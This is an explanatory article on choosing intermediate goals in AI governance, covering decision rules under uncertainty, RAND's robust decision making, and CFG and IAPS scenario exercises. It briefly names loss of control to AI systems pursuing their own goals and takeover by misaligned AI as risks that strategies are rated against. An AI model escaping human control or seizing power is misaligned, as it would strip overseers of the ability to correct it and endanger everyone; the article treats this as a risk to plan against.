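# Intermediate goals and milestones on the path to a safe AI transition

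## What an intermediate goal is and why strategists want one

In writing about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), an intermediate goal is something worth achieving in the coming years because it should help humanity get safely through the arrival of very powerful AI. Examples include keeping foreign spies away from the most capable models and giving governments enough technical staff to follow what AI companies are doing. Most people who look for such goals work in AI governance, the field that studies and tries to shape the laws, institutions and company practices around AI. Many of them disagree about the overall plan and hope to find things worth doing whichever plan turns out to be right.

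Strategists are preparing for the arrival of transformative AI. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran AI governance grants at the large philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), defined it in the funder's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020) as software that changes the course of the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. The definition doesn't specify the kind of system, so even a few narrow systems could qualify in the worst case, for instance if the United States and Russia automated key parts of nuclear command and this caused a war that neither intended. The AI transition is the period in which people develop transformative AI and bring it into general use.

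A frontier developer is a company or state body that trains the most capable AI models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. Training takes compute, or processing power, usually from many thousands of specialised chips in data centres. It produces a set of model weights, the numbers that the model learned. Weights are just data, so whoever holds a copy can run the model without paying for the training. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

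*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists four kinds of AI catastrophe. People might lose control of AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Malicious or careless users might cause mass harm, for example with biological weapons. Great powers might go to war over AI, or the world might lock in something like a permanent tyranny. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is at the pessimistic end of the field, and they expect loss of control by default. Many others think it is much less likely but still worth preparing for.

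Nobody knows how much time there is to prepare. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 stalls, keeps its recent pace, or accelerates dramatically as AI systems begin to speed up AI research. They describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. A good intermediate goal is appealing partly because today's evidence might be enough to show that it is worth reaching.

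### From the end down to a single rule

Rethink Priorities, a think tank, defined the term in its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which it sent to specialists in late 2022. An intermediate goal is any goal for reducing extreme risk from AI that is more specific and easier to act on than an aim such as reducing the risk of an existential accident (one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects), but less specific than a particular intervention. The survey gave two examples from global health and development: better or cheaper malaria vaccines, and higher literacy rates in sub-Saharan Africa. Both are much more specific than "end poverty" but leave open which laboratory or school to fund.

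The survey also asked for each respondent's theory of victory, meaning the main high-level plan by which humanity could manage transformative AI so that lasting good outcomes follow. Put together, these make a ladder:

- End: avoid a catastrophe from AI.
- Theory of victory: the leading states agree to slow AI development, and safety researchers use the time.
- Intermediate goal: model weights that state spies cannot steal.
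- Intervention: a procurement rule under which a government buys AI services only from data centres that meet a set security standard.

Each rung is supposed to help with the one above it, but any of these claims could be false. For example, theft is supposed to make the slowdown harder. In Barnett and Scher's account, a thief who copies the weights gets a frontier model without having to train one, and if the model is good at AI research, the thief can use it to build the next one. More groups can then work at the frontier, so a pause needs the consent of more groups, and everyone has a stronger reason to race. This seems right, but the theft wouldn't matter much if the rival state could soon train an equally good model by itself. And the procurement rule would be useless against a spy on the developer's own staff.

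Several interventions can serve the same intermediate goal. Muehlhauser (2023), in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, proposes security requirements for frontier models, public money for defensive security research, and clearer liability for developers whose negligent security leads to harm, all of which could make model weights harder to steal. One goal can also serve several theories of victory. Barnett and Scher want a worldwide halt to frontier development and strongly oppose a race by the US government, but they point out that work on preventing the spread of AI technology would help with either. For a strategist who hasn't settled on a theory of victory, or who has but doesn't expect to achieve it, this overlap is the main reason to care about intermediate goals.

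### Interventions, milestones and indicators

An intervention is something a particular actor does, such as Congress passing a law or a foundation making a grant. A goal is the condition the intervention should bring about. The two are hard to tell apart when the intervention creates something lasting. For example, Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work), wants the US government to set up a chip registry, a database with the location and owner of every AI chip above some performance threshold. A rough test of whether the registry is itself a goal is whether the government could get the same benefit another way. The benefit is knowing where the chips are, and the government could learn at least some of that without a registry. Marsh himself suggests starting with the intelligence agencies,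 which can look for data centres because they are large and run hot. So the knowledge is the goal, and the registry is one way to get it.

A milestone is a state of affairs short of the end that people can recognise when they reach it, and that makes the rest of the path easier. Many goals have no point at which they are complete. A government can always have more technical expertise, for example. A signed agreement between the US and China to check each other's large data centres would be both a goal and a milestone. Barnett and Scher want the world to have an "Off Switch" before anyone needs it, meaning the technical, legal and institutional machinery that could shut down dangerous AI projects worldwide. This is clearly a goal, but nobody could be sure that the switch worked until somebody used it, so it would be a milestone only if its builders also found a way to check, such as a rehearsal.

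An indicator is a measurement that people use to judge whether they are getting closer to a goal. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want Congress to give at least $84 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests advanced AI. Their think tank, the Institute for Progress, had earlier proposed a staff of 184. Anyone can check those numbers, but an agency with 184 staff would still fall short of the goal if no minister or president listened to it. Fist and colleagues consider CAISI's autonomy, including a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official, more important than its size.

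Security levels are a borderline case of an intermediate goal. SL5 is the top level on a scale from the research institute RAND, which grades the protection of model weights by the strongest attacker a developer can keep out. Strategists often write as if SL5 itself were the goal. This is harmless while the grade reflects what attackers can do, but less so once developers start working towards the grade rather than the protection it is meant to measure.

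### Why good goals are hard to find

Muehlhauser's 2020 essay for Open Philanthropy opens with a success in nuclear security. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, two American foundations funded a task force on its more than 27,000 nuclear weapons. The task force's report reached Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who sponsored a law that year to help the successor states decommission their stockpiles. By 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Muehlhauser cautions that the risks of AI may be nothing like those of loose warheads. The comparison is still useful because the foundations could assume that fewer loose warheads would be good.

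He could say the same of few goals in AI governance. Tighter regulation in the US and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might let states with lower safety standards take the lead. Faster AI progress might make politics less zero-sum by increasing economic growth, or it might leave too little time to solve the safety problems. In cases like these, it is unclear both whether anyone can achieve the goal and whether achieving it would do good or harm. He called the second doubt "sign uncertainty".

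He illustrated the cost with two imaginary grants of $1 million. The first has a 60% chance of doing nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit:

0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or $25,000 per unit.

The second has the same 40% chance of success, but a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm and only a 40% chance of doing nothing:

0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = 20 units, or $50,000 per unit.

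The second grant is twice as likely to help as to hurt, but is worth only half as much as the first. If the chance of harm rose to 40%, it would be worth nothing. A funder that likes long shots can tolerate many projects that fail, but far fewer that do harm. Muehlhauser said that sign uncertainty was often enough to push a goal below his funder's bar, and that he had no concrete list of goals to offer. Much of the money went instead to research, training and building the field.

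By 2021 Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing candidate goals with veterans of the field, and they still disagreed about most things, including whether slower AI progress would lower the risk. One policy practitioner replied that hardly anyone seemed to have tried to identify good goals, at least in public, and asked where to find lists of plausible goals or the tabletop exercises that other fields use for long-range planning. The practitioner had found some goals fairly easy to identify, such as making sure that key decision-makers are well equipped when the critical moment comes. Muehlhauser answered that people had done a fair amount of this work in private, but it had usually failed to convince anyone who wasn't already sympathetic to its conclusions. Even smarter government lacked general support, in some cases because sceptics thought it would make little difference, rather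 than do harm.

Both may have been right. Outsiders can't criticise or improve unpublished work, so its failure to persuade is only weak evidence that the problem is intractable.

More of this work has since been published. In 2022 Rethink Priorities asked its survey respondents about 53 candidate goals. The following year Muehlhauser wrote that "much has changed" and published his twelve policy ideas, warning that any of them might still turn out to do net harm. In 2026 Fist and colleagues looked for policies that the US would not regret if the risks they worry about from AI systems automating AI research prove unlikely. One of their five criteria is that a measure should have only small downsides, or bring clear benefits, even in that case.

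None of this has settled whether a given goal would do more good than harm. Marsh writes that some proposals look great at first but prove flawed when one traces their effects through a scenario. He is unsure about SL5 data centres, which are roughly the goal in the ladder above. They would massively reduce the risk of theft, but poor security is also "kind of like transparency" because a state that can spy on its rival's AI projects has some idea of how far along they are. Very good security might hide a burst of rapid progress from outsiders.

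### Three plans to test goals against

Whether that objection matters depends on what the rest of the world is doing, so a goal needs testing against more than one overall plan. Three theories of victory recur in the field. In one, an international moratorium keeps dangerous AI from being built. In another, a single power or AI system gets far enough ahead to stop everyone else. In the third, defensive technology stays permanently ahead of offensive technology. The plans used for testing are looser versions of these three.

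Under an agreed slowdown, the leading states, above all the US and China, accept limits on AI development and use the time for safety research. The agreement depends on verification, which lets each side check that the other is keeping its commitments without having to trust it. Proposed slowdowns vary widely in length. Barnett and Scher's halt could last decades, while the US–Chinese deal in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* delays superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040. The group offers this scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast, and its researchers told Axios' *First look* (2026) that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) drafted a treaty that they believe would be technically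 sufficient if it came into force today, but they concede that the political will to sign it does not exist.

In a single leading project, one state, usually the US, gathers talent and compute into one effort, gets well ahead of its rivals and uses the lead to make its systems safe. Marsh describes a version where the US builds up a lead of at least a year and then "burns" it on having AI systems do safety research. In more ambitious versions, the winner then prevents anyone else from building dangerous AI. (Bertrand Russell similarly suggested in 1945 that the US use its monopoly on the atomic bomb to insist on disarmament elsewhere.) The plan's great attraction is that it needs no treaty. But it works only if the lead is real, the rival doesn't respond with sabotage or war, and the people in charge don't abuse an extraordinary amount of power.

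In the plan that keeps many developers under rules and defences, companies in several countries continue to compete. Governments set requirements for testing, security and liability, while public and private money funds technologies that favour the defender, such as better cybersecurity and protection against pandemics. This plan is the closest of the three to the present situation, and it brings the benefits of AI quickly without giving one project control. Barnett and Scher doubt that it can last. They argue that biological weapons look easier to make than to defend against, and that governments will not leave companies in charge of a technology with so much military importance.

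Barnett and Scher rate four scenarios for the dangers they list. Three of these correspond roughly to the test plans, although their "Light-Touch" world has weaker rules than the plan with many developers:

| Scenario | Nearest test plan | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Agreed slowdown | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | Single leading project | High | Low | High | High |
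| Light-Touch | Many developers | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | None | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The ratings are the judgement of two people who favour the first row, and someone more optimistic about controlling AI would fill in the loss-of-control column quite differently.

The three plans are a testing device and don't cover every possible future. They leave out the world in the last row of the table, where great powers hold back each other's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. The actual future could also combine the plans or move from one to another. For example, a government might start a national project, decide it had become too dangerous to continue, and seek a treaty.

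## How to test whether a goal holds up across different futures

Nobody knows which of the three plans the world will follow, if any. A strategist choosing goals now can still ask how each goal would do under an agreed slowdown, a single leading project, and many developers under rules and defences. A goal is robust in sign if it does no net harm under any of these plans, and robust in size if it does substantial good under all of them. Robustness in sign is a weak requirement, since a goal that made no difference would meet it. But it removes the uncertainty about whether a goal helps or harms, which put Muehlhauser off so many candidates.

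Deciding which goal to pursue when time and money are short takes a decision rule as well as these definitions. Different rules for choosing under uncertainty sometimes point to different goals.

### Four goals and three plans

Suppose a strategist can push for only one of four goals and has scored how much good each would do under each plan, with harm as a negative number. The scores here are invented to show how the rules work.

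| Goal | Agreed slowdown | Single project | Many developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure weights | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Widening one country's lead | −2 | 3 | 0 |
| Government expertise | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Secure weights matter most to the single project, which loses its lead if a rival copies the model. A slowdown depends on verification tools, which a project that relies on no treaty doesn't need. The single project exists to widen one country's lead, but doing so makes other states less willing to agree to a slowdown. Expertise helps under every plan, though less in a project that would hire the best people anyway.

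On these scores, widening the lead is the only goal that isn't robust in sign. Secure weights and expertise are also robust in size if a score of 1 counts as substantial, but no goal is if the threshold is 2.

Dominance is the least controversial rule. One goal dominates another if it does at least as well under every plan and better under at least one, and nobody should choose a dominated goal. Here secure weights dominate widening the lead, because they do equally well under the single project and better under the other two plans. So a strategist who could pursue either never needs to widen the lead, however sure they are that a single project is coming. Dominance can't settle the choice among the remaining goals, because for any two of them, each does better than the other under some plan.

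A cautious strategist might use a rule called maximin, which is to choose the goal whose lowest score is highest. *Principles of Choice in Games Against Nature* notes that this rule depends only on the order of the payoffs, so the choice would be the same if the −2 in the table were −200. This is convenient in a field where nobody has reliable numbers, but the rule can also be absurdly cautious. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines a bet in which you lose a penny if a bag contains a red tetrahedron with certain letters in green ink, and win a million pounds if it doesn't. Anyone who follows maximin has to turn the bet down. A strategist who follows it might likewise reject an excellent goal because of one remote way it could backfire.

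Another rule uses regret, which is the gap between a goal's score under a plan and the best score any goal gets under that plan. The best scores for the three plans in the table are 3, 3 and 2. Expertise scores 1 under the single project, so its regret there is 3 − 1 = 2. The strategist finds each goal's largest regret and picks the goal for which it is smallest.

| Goal | Worst case | Regret: slowdown | Regret: single project | Regret: many developers | Maximum regret |
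|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure weights | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Widening one country's lead | −2 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Government expertise | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Secure weights and expertise tie under both rules, each with a worst case of 1 and a maximum regret of 2. To choose between them, the strategist needs a different rule or a view about which plan is more likely.

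### Adding credences

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. With a credence for each plan, the strategist can work out each goal's expected value by multiplying its scores by the credences and adding up. Let *p* be the credence in the single project, and split the rest equally between the slowdown and many developers. For widening the lead, this gives

3p + ((1 − p)/2) × (−2 + 0) = 4p − 1.

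The same sum gives 1 + 2p for secure weights, 2 − 2p for verification tools and 2 − p for expertise.

If the only choice is between widening the lead and expertise, widening the lead, the fragile goal, has a higher expected value than expertise, the robust one, when 4p − 1 is greater than 2 − p, or when p is above 0.6. Someone who is 70% confident in a single project expects 1.8 from widening the lead and 1.3 from expertise. But if secure weights are also available, the same person should prefer those, at 2.4. Some strategists argue that robustness is the wrong aim altogether.

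Secure weights beat expertise whenever p is above one third, so the strategist only needs to judge whether p is above or below that value, not forecast it precisely. The equal split also matters, because under it verification tools never come out ahead. But if the strategist's credence in a slowdown is above 0.6, verification tools are the best of the four goals, however the strategist divides the remaining credence.

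Giving every future the same weight doesn't solve this, because the result then depends on how finely the strategist divides the futures. With three futures, secure weights and expertise tie again, at 5/3 each. But if the strategist splits the single project into two futures, one run by a government and one by a company, with the same scores, the single project counts for half the total instead of a third, and secure weights win by 2 to 1.5.

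Schwarz cites a proof by Gustafsson (2023) that no decision rule without probabilities can satisfy five conditions at once. One condition is that adding an option shouldn't change how two existing options compare, and the regret rule fails it. If the strategist removes verification tools from the list, the best available score under a slowdown drops from 3 to 2. The maximum regret of secure weights then falls to 1, while that of expertise stays at 2. Removing a goal that the strategist would not have chosen under the rule therefore leads them to choose secure weights.

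For this reason, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, prefer a fixed threshold to regret. The strategist decides in advance what counts as good enough, then chooses the option that meets that standard across the widest range of futures. They add that an absolute standard fits catastrophes better. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it, but regret in the technical sense would then be zero. In the example, a threshold of 1 leaves secure weights and expertise tied. At a threshold of 2, expertise is good enough under two plans and every other goal under only one. At 3, expertise comes last. The fixed threshold removes the dependence on the menu of options, but the result now depends heavily on where the strategist sets the threshold.

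### Looking for the futures where a plan fails

RAND developed a method called robust decision making (RDM) for cases where drawing up the list of futures is a large part of the problem. It is meant for what RAND calls deep uncertainty, where the people involved don't know, or can't agree on, how actions lead to outcomes or how likely future events are. Lempert and Popper trace the method to the early 1990s, when they were separately studying climate change and eastern European countries' move to market economies, and their colleague Steve Bankes was asking how an imperfect computer model could still inform a decision.

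*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a repeated process for testing and revising a plan. Decision-makers set out their goals, their options and what they are unsure about. Analysts then run a computer model of a proposed plan under hundreds or thousands of different sets of assumptions, and search the results for the conditions that separate failures from successes. The decision-makers consider changes that would prevent the failures, weigh whether these are worth the trouble, and put the revised plan through the same test. They stop when they have a plan that performs well across a wide range of futures, though not necessarily all of them.

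One example is the 2005 plan of a water agency in southern California, which hadn't considered climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 possible futures out to 2030. The agency counted the plan as failing if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the agency's best estimate, and it failed in about 120 of the futures. The main cause was a combination of at least 10% less rain and snow, at least a 3% drop in how much of it seeped into the aquifers, and a larger effect of climate on imported water than the agency expected. If only one or two of these happened, the plan did reasonably well.

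Most of the improvement came from a fairly simple change. The agency could keep the same near-term actions but compare projected supply and demand every five years, and take corrective steps if the gap grew too large. That alone cut the number of failures to about 30. The agency chose this adaptive plan and added some extra recycling and water storage, which brought the number down to 25. According to Lempert and colleagues, the process won over even ratepayers who doubted climate change, perhaps because nobody had to agree on a forecast first.

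In another case, a single assumption decided the argument. In 2007, the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Two government bodies estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 uncertain quantities and found that the two that mattered most were the likelihood of a large attack and the share of uninsured losses Congress would cover. The guarantee saved taxpayers money at almost any level of compensation above zero.

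AI strategists can't copy the method in full, because nobody has a trustworthy simulation of how, say, a security rule for data centres would affect relations between the US and China. They can still follow the loop without a computer, but they have to reason through the scenarios themselves, as the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) did in two exercises. People can consider far fewer futures this way, with much more room for error in each.

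Secure weights looked safe in the invented example, so a critic should look for a future where they do badly. Suppose the main danger is that a few people in charge of the most capable AI abuse their power. Tight security would keep the model away from anyone who could act as a counterweight, and might also hide what its owners were doing with it. Suppose secure weights score −1 in this fourth future, expertise scores 1, and no goal scores higher. Secure weights are then no longer robust in sign, and their worst case falls from 1 to −1, so expertise wins under maximin. But their regret in the new future is 1 − (−1) = 2, no more than their previous maximum, and the regret rule still gives a tie.

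The next step is to repair the goal rather than drop it. The strategist might ask for secure weights plus outside inspectors who can see what the owners do with the model, which might raise the score from −1 to 0. An adaptive version, like the water agency's, could make inspections compulsory once the number of frontier developers falls below some level. The critic then searches again, because the inspectors themselves could steal the weights.

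With enough imagination, someone can find a future in which any given goal does harm. Even expertise could do harm, for instance if the experts work for a government that abuses its power. A goal can therefore only be robust across a particular list of futures, and somebody has to decide which ones are plausible enough to include. That decision is a rough judgement of probability, even if nobody writes down a number.

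Mogensen and Thorstad raise a similar objection to counting. Preferring the plan that works in the largest share of futures amounts to treating every future on the list as equally likely. They discuss an early RDM study of carbon taxes and technology subsidies, which used a search algorithm to pick 1,611 futures to represent a space too large to analyze in full. A policy that worked in 90% of those futures wouldn't necessarily have a 90% chance of working. They also point out that nobody can yet check RDM's record on long-term policy, because the long-term outcomes are still in the future. These objections apply less to searching for failures than to counting, because even one plausible future in which a goal backfires is worth knowing about, however many others are on the list.

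### Where the scenarios come from

Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy research group, recommends planning with scenarios because forecasts about AI have been poor. Experts disagree widely, and their answers shift with the wording of the question. Forecasters like to start from a base rate, or how often similar things have happened, but there are no past transitions to transformative AI to count. In a 2019 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, AI predictions only narrowly beat chance. Forecasts on another set of AI questions did somewhat better, with an error score of 0.207 on yes-or-no questions. Perfect foresight would score 0, and answering "50%" every time would score 0.25. In a later tournament, AI experts and forecasters with strong track records debated for months and still didn't converge on the risk of extinction from AI.

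To build scenarios, planners choose a few strategic parameters, features of the world that determine what kind of strategy makes sense, such as the time left until transformative AI and the difficulty of alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend). Three values for each of these two parameters give nine scenarios, few enough for a person to think through. The number grows quickly as planners add parameters. Convergence Analysis describes a study of EU competition law by Hua and Belfield with five parameters, which give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 486 combinations. Kilian and colleagues used 14 parameters, which give 15,116,544.

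Hua and Belfield limited the number of scenarios by varying one parameter at a time, but this can hide how parameters interact. For example, a planner might prefer late AI to early AI and easy alignment to hard alignment, yet not prefer late AI when alignment is easy, because delay might then only postpone the benefits. Kilian and colleagues instead surveyed experts and used software to group their forecasts into four scenarios. Four is manageable, but this method brings back the reliance on expert forecasts that scenario planning was supposed to reduce.

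Convergence Analysis presents scenarios as a complement to forecasting. Few strategies will work in every future, so strategists eventually have to judge which futures are more likely, and scenarios help show which forecasts would be useful. In the invented example, a good argument that the chance of a single project is 10% rather than 50% would be very useful to the strategist. An argument that it is 70% rather than 50% wouldn't affect the decision, because secure weights are the best choice at either probability.

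### Working backward and working forward

One way to find candidate goals for these tests is to start from a good end state and ask what must happen before it. Suppose the end state is a slowdown that the US and China both keep to. Neither would sign without a way to check on the other, and checking requires tools that take years to develop. So building those tools is a goal now, even though nothing happening this year shows the need for them. Convergence Analysis suggests that designing a strategy to reach one outcome is more straightforward than designing one to avoid many.

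The weakness is that the results depend entirely on the chosen end state. Someone who works backward from a single leading project will soon make widening one country's lead a goal, and has no particular reason to notice its −2 score under a slowdown. They will also miss goals that matter mainly if their plan fails, such as being able to respond to an emergency. And the end state may be less safe than it looks. Convergence Analysis points out that a constant 1% yearly risk of existential catastrophe compounds to about 63% over a century. A strategist who starts from a world like that may find the steps that lead to a few good decades but none that would keep the world safe for longer.

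The other way is to start from the present, let events unfold under different assumptions, and ask what people in each scenario would wish they had prepared. This is better at showing how others react, such as how a rival state responds when it sees the lead widening. It also identifies goals, such as expertise, that help in many different crises. But people tend to wish for whatever would help with the immediate crisis. By the time the players in a scenario want verification tools, it may be too late to build them. A scenario that follows today's pressures may also never reach a good end state, so it shows little about what one would require. It also can't include developments its writers didn't think of.

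(RAND uses "backward" in another sense. When Lempert and colleagues describe RDM as running the analysis backward, they mean that it starts with a plan instead of a forecast. The test itself still runs forward, from the plan to its consequences.)

End states are useful for proposing goals, and scenarios are useful for finding their weaknesses. It is important to test each candidate goal in futures other than the one it came from. Verification tools, for example, will always look good in a scenario that ends with a treaty. They face a harder test in scenarios without a treaty, where they score 0 or 1 in the invented example.

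## Two exercises that tested policy goals against several futures

Two think tanks have tested policy goals this way without a computer model. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), which works on European technology policy, rated policy options for Europe in five possible futures. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, asked how policy objectives would fare under nine different plans for the AI transition. Both sets of ratings are the judgement of a few researchers.

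### CFG's five futures

The futures come from CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, which came out in July 2025:

- Plateau: progress slows because training data runs short and AI agents stay unreliable. Europe catches up, and open-weight models spread.
- Big AI: progress continues at its current pace, and a few dominant companies control the most capable systems.
- Arms Race: AI becomes a main front in the rivalry between the US and China, and both put speed ahead of safety.
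- Diplomacy: a serious incident, or credible evidence of catastrophic risk, leads governments to negotiate safety standards, verification and perhaps pauses.
- Takeoff: AI systems fully automate AI research, and each improvement speeds up the next.

Diplomacy is close to the agreed slowdown, and Plateau and Big AI are both versions of the plan with many developers. The single leading project has no exact counterpart, because in Arms Race the US has only a small lead over China. Takeoff describes the speed of progress, so it could happen under any of the three test plans.

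To build the futures, CFG listed 25 features of the world that could change important decisions about AI, then kept nine that were as causally independent as possible. These included whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster and whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. Treating each feature as a yes-or-no question gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations. Staff discarded those they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest by similarity.

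These cuts affect what the futures can test. The team removed arms races without automated AI research because it thought AI would then be unlikely to become a national security priority. It also left out futures where powerful open-weight models spread without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse mattered more for policy and the team wanted a manageable number of scenarios. Leaving these futures out is reasonable for contingency planning, but it was bound to make one of the options CFG later recommended, research to harden open-weight models against misuse, look more useful.

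### From forty options to twenty

For CFG's *AI Preparedness*, which followed in 2026, the team drew up a longlist of more than forty policy options. Seven staff members independently rated each option from 1 to 3 for urgency, political tractability and difficulty of implementation. They assessed robustness without a score, judging how the option would perform in each future and noting where it would be particularly valuable and where it might backfire. They also stated their confidence in recommending each option and voted for their ten favourites.

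An option was flagged as potentially controversial if three or more of the seven saw significant downsides in particular futures, or thought its value depended heavily on which future occurred. A flag didn't rule an option out. CFG kept the twenty options that did well across the futures, giving extra weight to those with high confidence and many votes.

The result is a broad programme for European technology policy, including a single capital market, faster permits for data centres and an AI version of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Only public investment in AI safety science has the best mark on all three scales. The single capital market is just as urgent but has the worst mark on the other two scales, so an option can look good in every future and still be very hard to achieve.

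Six options are "very urgent" in the summary, and the scorecards for the individual options agree:

- a single EU capital market
- hiring AI experts into government
- special zones for building data centres
- AI-powered cyber defence
- research to harden models against misuse
- foundational safety science.

The conclusion also lists six very urgent options, but only four match those in the scorecards. It omits hiring experts and hardening models, and instead includes streamlining digital regulation and strengthening Europe's leverage over the semiconductor supply chain, two options that scored only 2 for urgency. This is probably an editing mistake, and the scorecards are more reliable. It matters because a minister who read only the conclusion would learn that national governments could start hiring experts immediately, but not that this was one of CFG's top priorities.

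### Two options in all five futures

Hiring AI experts scores 3 for urgency, 2 for tractability and 3 for difficulty. Verification infrastructure has the same scores except for a 2 on urgency. They differ more when one follows them through the five futures:

| Future | Hiring AI experts | Verification infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Valuable for managing the use of AI, though less is at stake | Less needed at once, but a calm period is a good time to build it |
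| Big AI | Important for regulating dominant companies | Moderately valuable, for enforcing competition policy |
| Arms Race | Essential for assessing risks and acting decisively | Essential for making commitments credible |
| Diplomacy | Vital for negotiating agreements and designing checks | Essential for pauses and safety standards |
| Takeoff | Essential for assessing risks and acting decisively | Important for keeping objective records when people can't follow what AI systems do |

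On these ratings, government expertise in AI and verification both help in every future considered, but only expertise clearly helps by a similar amount in each. Governments need to understand AI whether they are regulating a company or negotiating with a rival, whereas verification is most useful when someone has made a commitment that is worth checking.

CFG rates verification "essential" in its Arms Race scenario, which is surprising. In the previous section's invented example, verification tools scored 0 under a single leading project because no one had signed an agreement. CFG's scenario is more hopeful, since near-miss crises can force the great powers into an uneasy balance, with Europe and neutral countries setting up the monitoring. If the US and China stayed hostile and refused outside access, the monitoring infrastructure might go unused for years. CFG acknowledges that success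 depends on both countries taking part, but its Arms Race rating leaves out this condition.

### How much the scores can show

CFG required each included option to have value across several futures, so the fact that all twenty do well across the futures isn't independent evidence that robust policies are common. The options that failed would better show how demanding the test was, but the written report doesn't name them or the ones that received a flag. None of the twenty robustness ratings includes a future where the option does harm. Some of the dropped options may have been fragile, while others may have had few votes.

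The evaluators were also colleagues. Seven opinions are better than one because individual mistakes tend to cancel out, but shared mistakes don't. If the errors of *n* evaluators are equally large on average and any two have a correlation of *r*, their average is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent evaluators. For seven people and a correlation of 0.5, this gives 7/4, or fewer than two. The true correlation is unknown, but these seven share an employer, and most of the longlist came from CFG's own scenario work and a paper its researchers had co-written. Scoring separately stops people from deferring to whoever speaks first in a meeting. It doesn't help much with assumptions they all brought to the exercise.

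A more basic limitation is that CFG was asking what would strengthen Europe, which often makes the world safer too, but not always. CFG rates its special zones for data centres as important in Diplomacy because they could host secure verification infrastructure. Someone concerned only with global risk might score them negatively there, since inspectors would have to watch each new site that can train frontier models. Similarly, CFG argues that Europe should provide verification because the US and China could never trust a system they ran between themselves. If they did manage to run one, as the US and the Soviet Union did for missiles under their 1987 treaty, Europe would lose its role without leaving the world any worse off.

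CFG also scores each option separately, although it warns governments not to pick and choose. For example, an AI version of CERN would need the computing power that the special zones are meant to attract. If Europe had an even chance of building the zones and, once they were built, an even chance of founding the institution, it would have only a one in four chance of getting both. Separate scoring also understates the value of hiring in-house technical staff, because CFG says governments need such staff to carry out any of its recommendations well.

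Finally, a policy can change which future arrives, as CFG recognises, but the scores only cover how well it does once a future is given. Suppose Diplomacy is worth 10, Arms Race is worth 2, and each has a 50% chance, for an expected value of 6. A policy adds 1 in both futures but makes rivals nervous, which cuts the chance of Diplomacy to 30%. The expected value is now

0.3 × 11 + 0.7 × 3 = 5.4.

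The policy helps in every future on the list but still does harm overall. Showing that a goal helps in every future is therefore weaker protection than it appears, unless the strategist also asks how the goal affects the odds of each future.

### Nine plans instead of five futures

The IAPS study *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, compares plans rather than futures. It uses "strategic vision" to mean much the same as "theory of victory". Its nine visions differ in how far governments get involved, how centralised AI development is, and how the great powers deal with each other.

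Delaney and colleagues rate each vision on its feasibility and on three risks: a takeover by misaligned AI, wars caused by competition over AI, and a small group using AI to concentrate power in its own hands. They use a colour scale from green through yellow to red, and call the ratings subjective. They then consider how desirable various policy objectives would be under each vision.

CFG's method suits a government that can't control which future arrives. The IAPS method tests goals against plans, which a government can choose, so it suits people who disagree about the overall plan and want to know what they can still work on together. A goal might pass only one of these tests. For example, preparing for the collapse of a treaty is useful in a future where diplomacy fails, but few people would include that failure in their plan.

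Delaney and colleagues argue that the choice between visions depends on cruxes, factual uncertainties that affect how achievable and desirable each vision is, such as the pace of AI progress and how far AI will transform geopolitics. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, a separate comparison of three strategies, shows how such uncertainties can affect the choice. Cooperative development does best if there is plenty of time and alignment is fairly easy. Seeking a strategic advantage becomes more viable if time is shorter or alignment is moderately difficult, especially if cooperation looks unlikely. If alignment is very hard or time extremely short, a global moratorium may be necessary, although it is the least feasible of the three. Someone who comes to believe that alignment is very hard might therefore stop seeking a strategic advantage and support a moratorium. They would then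 see a national lead as an obstacle rather than a goal, but they would still have no reason to want model weights stolen.

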